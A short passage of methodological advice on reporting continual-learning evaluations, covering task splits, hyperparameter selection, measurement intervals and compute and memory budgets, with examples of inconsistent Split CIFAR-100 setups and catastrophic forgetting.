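- **How the evaluator made the cut.** The name of a benchmark is not enough. Korte and colleagues found Split CIFAR-100 in use with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, often grouped at random in each run.
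- **How the researchers chose the settings.** They should say which data they used, whether those data included later tasks, and how many settings they tried. Joshi and colleagues show why the choice of scores matters as well: one of their models reached 64.26% on tool use, which looks like a success until one tests the science it had learned just before and largely forgotten.
- **How often they measured accuracy.** The interval should be in training steps, and the lowest score should appear beside the final one.
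- **How much computation and memory the learner could use.** The total number of training steps is a better unit than passes per task. Memory should include stored examples, saved copies of the network and importance values. Research on data streams often allows one pass, little time per example and memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and an evaluator can enforce all three limits without defining a task.
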